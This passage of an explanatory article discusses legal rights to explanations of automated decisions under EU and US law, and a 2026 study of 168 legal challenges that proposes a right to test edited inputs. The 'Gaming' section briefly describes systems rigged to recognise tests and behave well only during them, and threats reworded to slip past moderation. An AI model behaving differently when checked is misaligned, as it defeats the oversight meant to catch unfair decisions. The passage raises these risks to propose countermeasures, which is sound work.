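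Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and people whose reports the platform rejected can complain too. If the complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint procedure but not from the statement of reasons. The author can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which can't impose a binding settlement.

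### Credit denials in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

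Suppose a lender's classifier reads a letter that says "My income fell during maternity leave" and the explanation marks "maternity". Giving the applicant that word as the reason would be specific but improper, and it could be evidence of sex discrimination. The law permits "insufficient income" as a reason, but it is accurate only if income affected the decision. Someone has to check this before turning marked words into stated reasons, for example by replacing "maternity leave" with "a business trip" and rerunning the classifier.

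This duty concerns credit, and federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22 or of the Digital Services Act's statement of reasons. An American whose post a platform removes therefore usually depends on the platform's own appeals process.

### What 168 cases can tell us about evidence

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that laws like these concentrate on telling people why they lost and neglect their ability to check the explanation. Stewart, an independent researcher, collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic systems from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence, such as the system's outputs or patterns across many decisions, got a favourable outcome in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for those without access.

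Stewart also compared cases by how well the organisation had explained its decision:

| Explanation given | Favourable outcomes with access to evidence | Favourable outcomes without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

On these figures, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. However, the figures add up to 108 and 13 cases, not the 109 and 11 in the main result.

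Stewart coded every case alone. Stewart reread 50 cases two weeks later and reached the same answer about access for 47 of them, which shows consistency but can't reveal a bias present in both readings. Stewart also says that selection almost certainly explains much of the difference. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants may drop a case when the evidence disappoints them, and some claimants may get access because their cases are strong. The paper therefore presents the result as a diagnosis of where challenges fail, not as proof that access causes claimants to win.

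The selection problem may be worse than that, because the regulators' actions Stewart included were settlements above $50,000, consent decrees and formal findings, nearly all of which are successes by definition. Stewart also counted a case as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how well they had prepared.

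Six cases against online platforms raise a further doubt. Stewart codes them as having full access and attributes their failure to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But the courts dismissed these lawsuits before the parties would normally exchange evidence. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled on what counts as aiding terrorism, not on Section 230. Moving all six to the group without access would change the results to 1 of 17 in that group and 101 of 103 in the group with access. The contrast would grow, but partly because claimants usually get evidence only if their lawsuit survives the early stages. None of the six cases concerned a post that a platform had wrongly removed.

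### A right to test changed inputs

Stewart proposes making what-if queries a legal right. The affected person could ask for access within 30 days of a decision and run up to 50 tests on the model version that made it. If the organisation hadn't kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. The person would see scores, confidence intervals and rankings, but not the model's internals.

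An edit would count as evidence if it kept the meaning that matters to the decision but still changed the outcome or changed the score substantially. The organisation would then have to justify the difference. In Stewart's example, an employer's system scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, a difference the employer would struggle to defend. Replacing "J2EE, SOAP" with "Spring Boot, REST" raises it to 0.69, but the employer could easily justify that difference because those are different programming tools.

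The user who posted about the audition could submit her rewording, "I will do well at the audition tomorrow", which means the same and scores 0.10. This is better evidence than deleting "kill", because the platform can't reply that she removed the threat. But someone who posted "I will kill him tomorrow" could also submit "I will end his life tomorrow", and the score would fall from 0.90 to 0.20. Both tests show that the classifier reacts to a word more than to its meaning. Only the first user deserves to have her post restored, so Stewart treats such a result as a ground for appeal and not for automatic reversal.

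Stewart expects few people to use the right. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit records, equal to about 4% of people with active credit. At $5 to $10 each, handling them costs $40 million to $80 million a year. But correcting a record is simpler than judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so human review would probably cost more. Demand may also be low because people don't know about the right. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Explanations can also make people less inclined to appeal.

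The tests reveal the model's outputs and not its weights, so they expose less of a company's trade secrets than the formula that the expert in Vienna wanted would have. If a company still objects, a court could examine the sensitive material privately, as the Court of Justice of the European Union allows.

**Gaming.** Stewart calculates that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of a typical model's possible inputs, too few to reconstruct the model. But someone who wants to post a real threat needs only one wording that passes moderation. For moderation, Stewart describes limited or supervised access in one place and direct access in another. A proposed cap of ten queries a month across all applications would stop anyone from using the 50 allowed for a single decision.

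Organisations could also cheat by having the system recognise common tests and behave well during them. Stewart compares this to carmakers' emissions fraud and recommends unannounced checks with unfamiliar edits. A cryptographic proof of which model ran during the test would also help.

The table sets the existing duties against what an explanation would need in order to meet them.

| Legal duty | Property the explanation needs | Would marked words be enough? |
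|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15: explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Faithful, intelligible, and clear about which personal data counted and how | No, but they could help if the platform adds the threshold and the effect of changing a word |
| GDPR, Article 22: allow human intervention and a challenge | Faithful and detailed enough for a reviewer to see where the system may have gone wrong | No, the reviewer also needs the full text and the power to reverse the decision |
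| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complete about the main elements, and clear about what people decided | No, they may show some elements but not the system's role |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17: give a statement of reasons | Specific about the content, and linked to a legal or contractual ground | No, the ground is missing |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act: give specific principal reasons | Faithful to the factors the lender considered, and stated as reasons for refusing credit | Only if someone translates them into reasons and checks that these are accurate |
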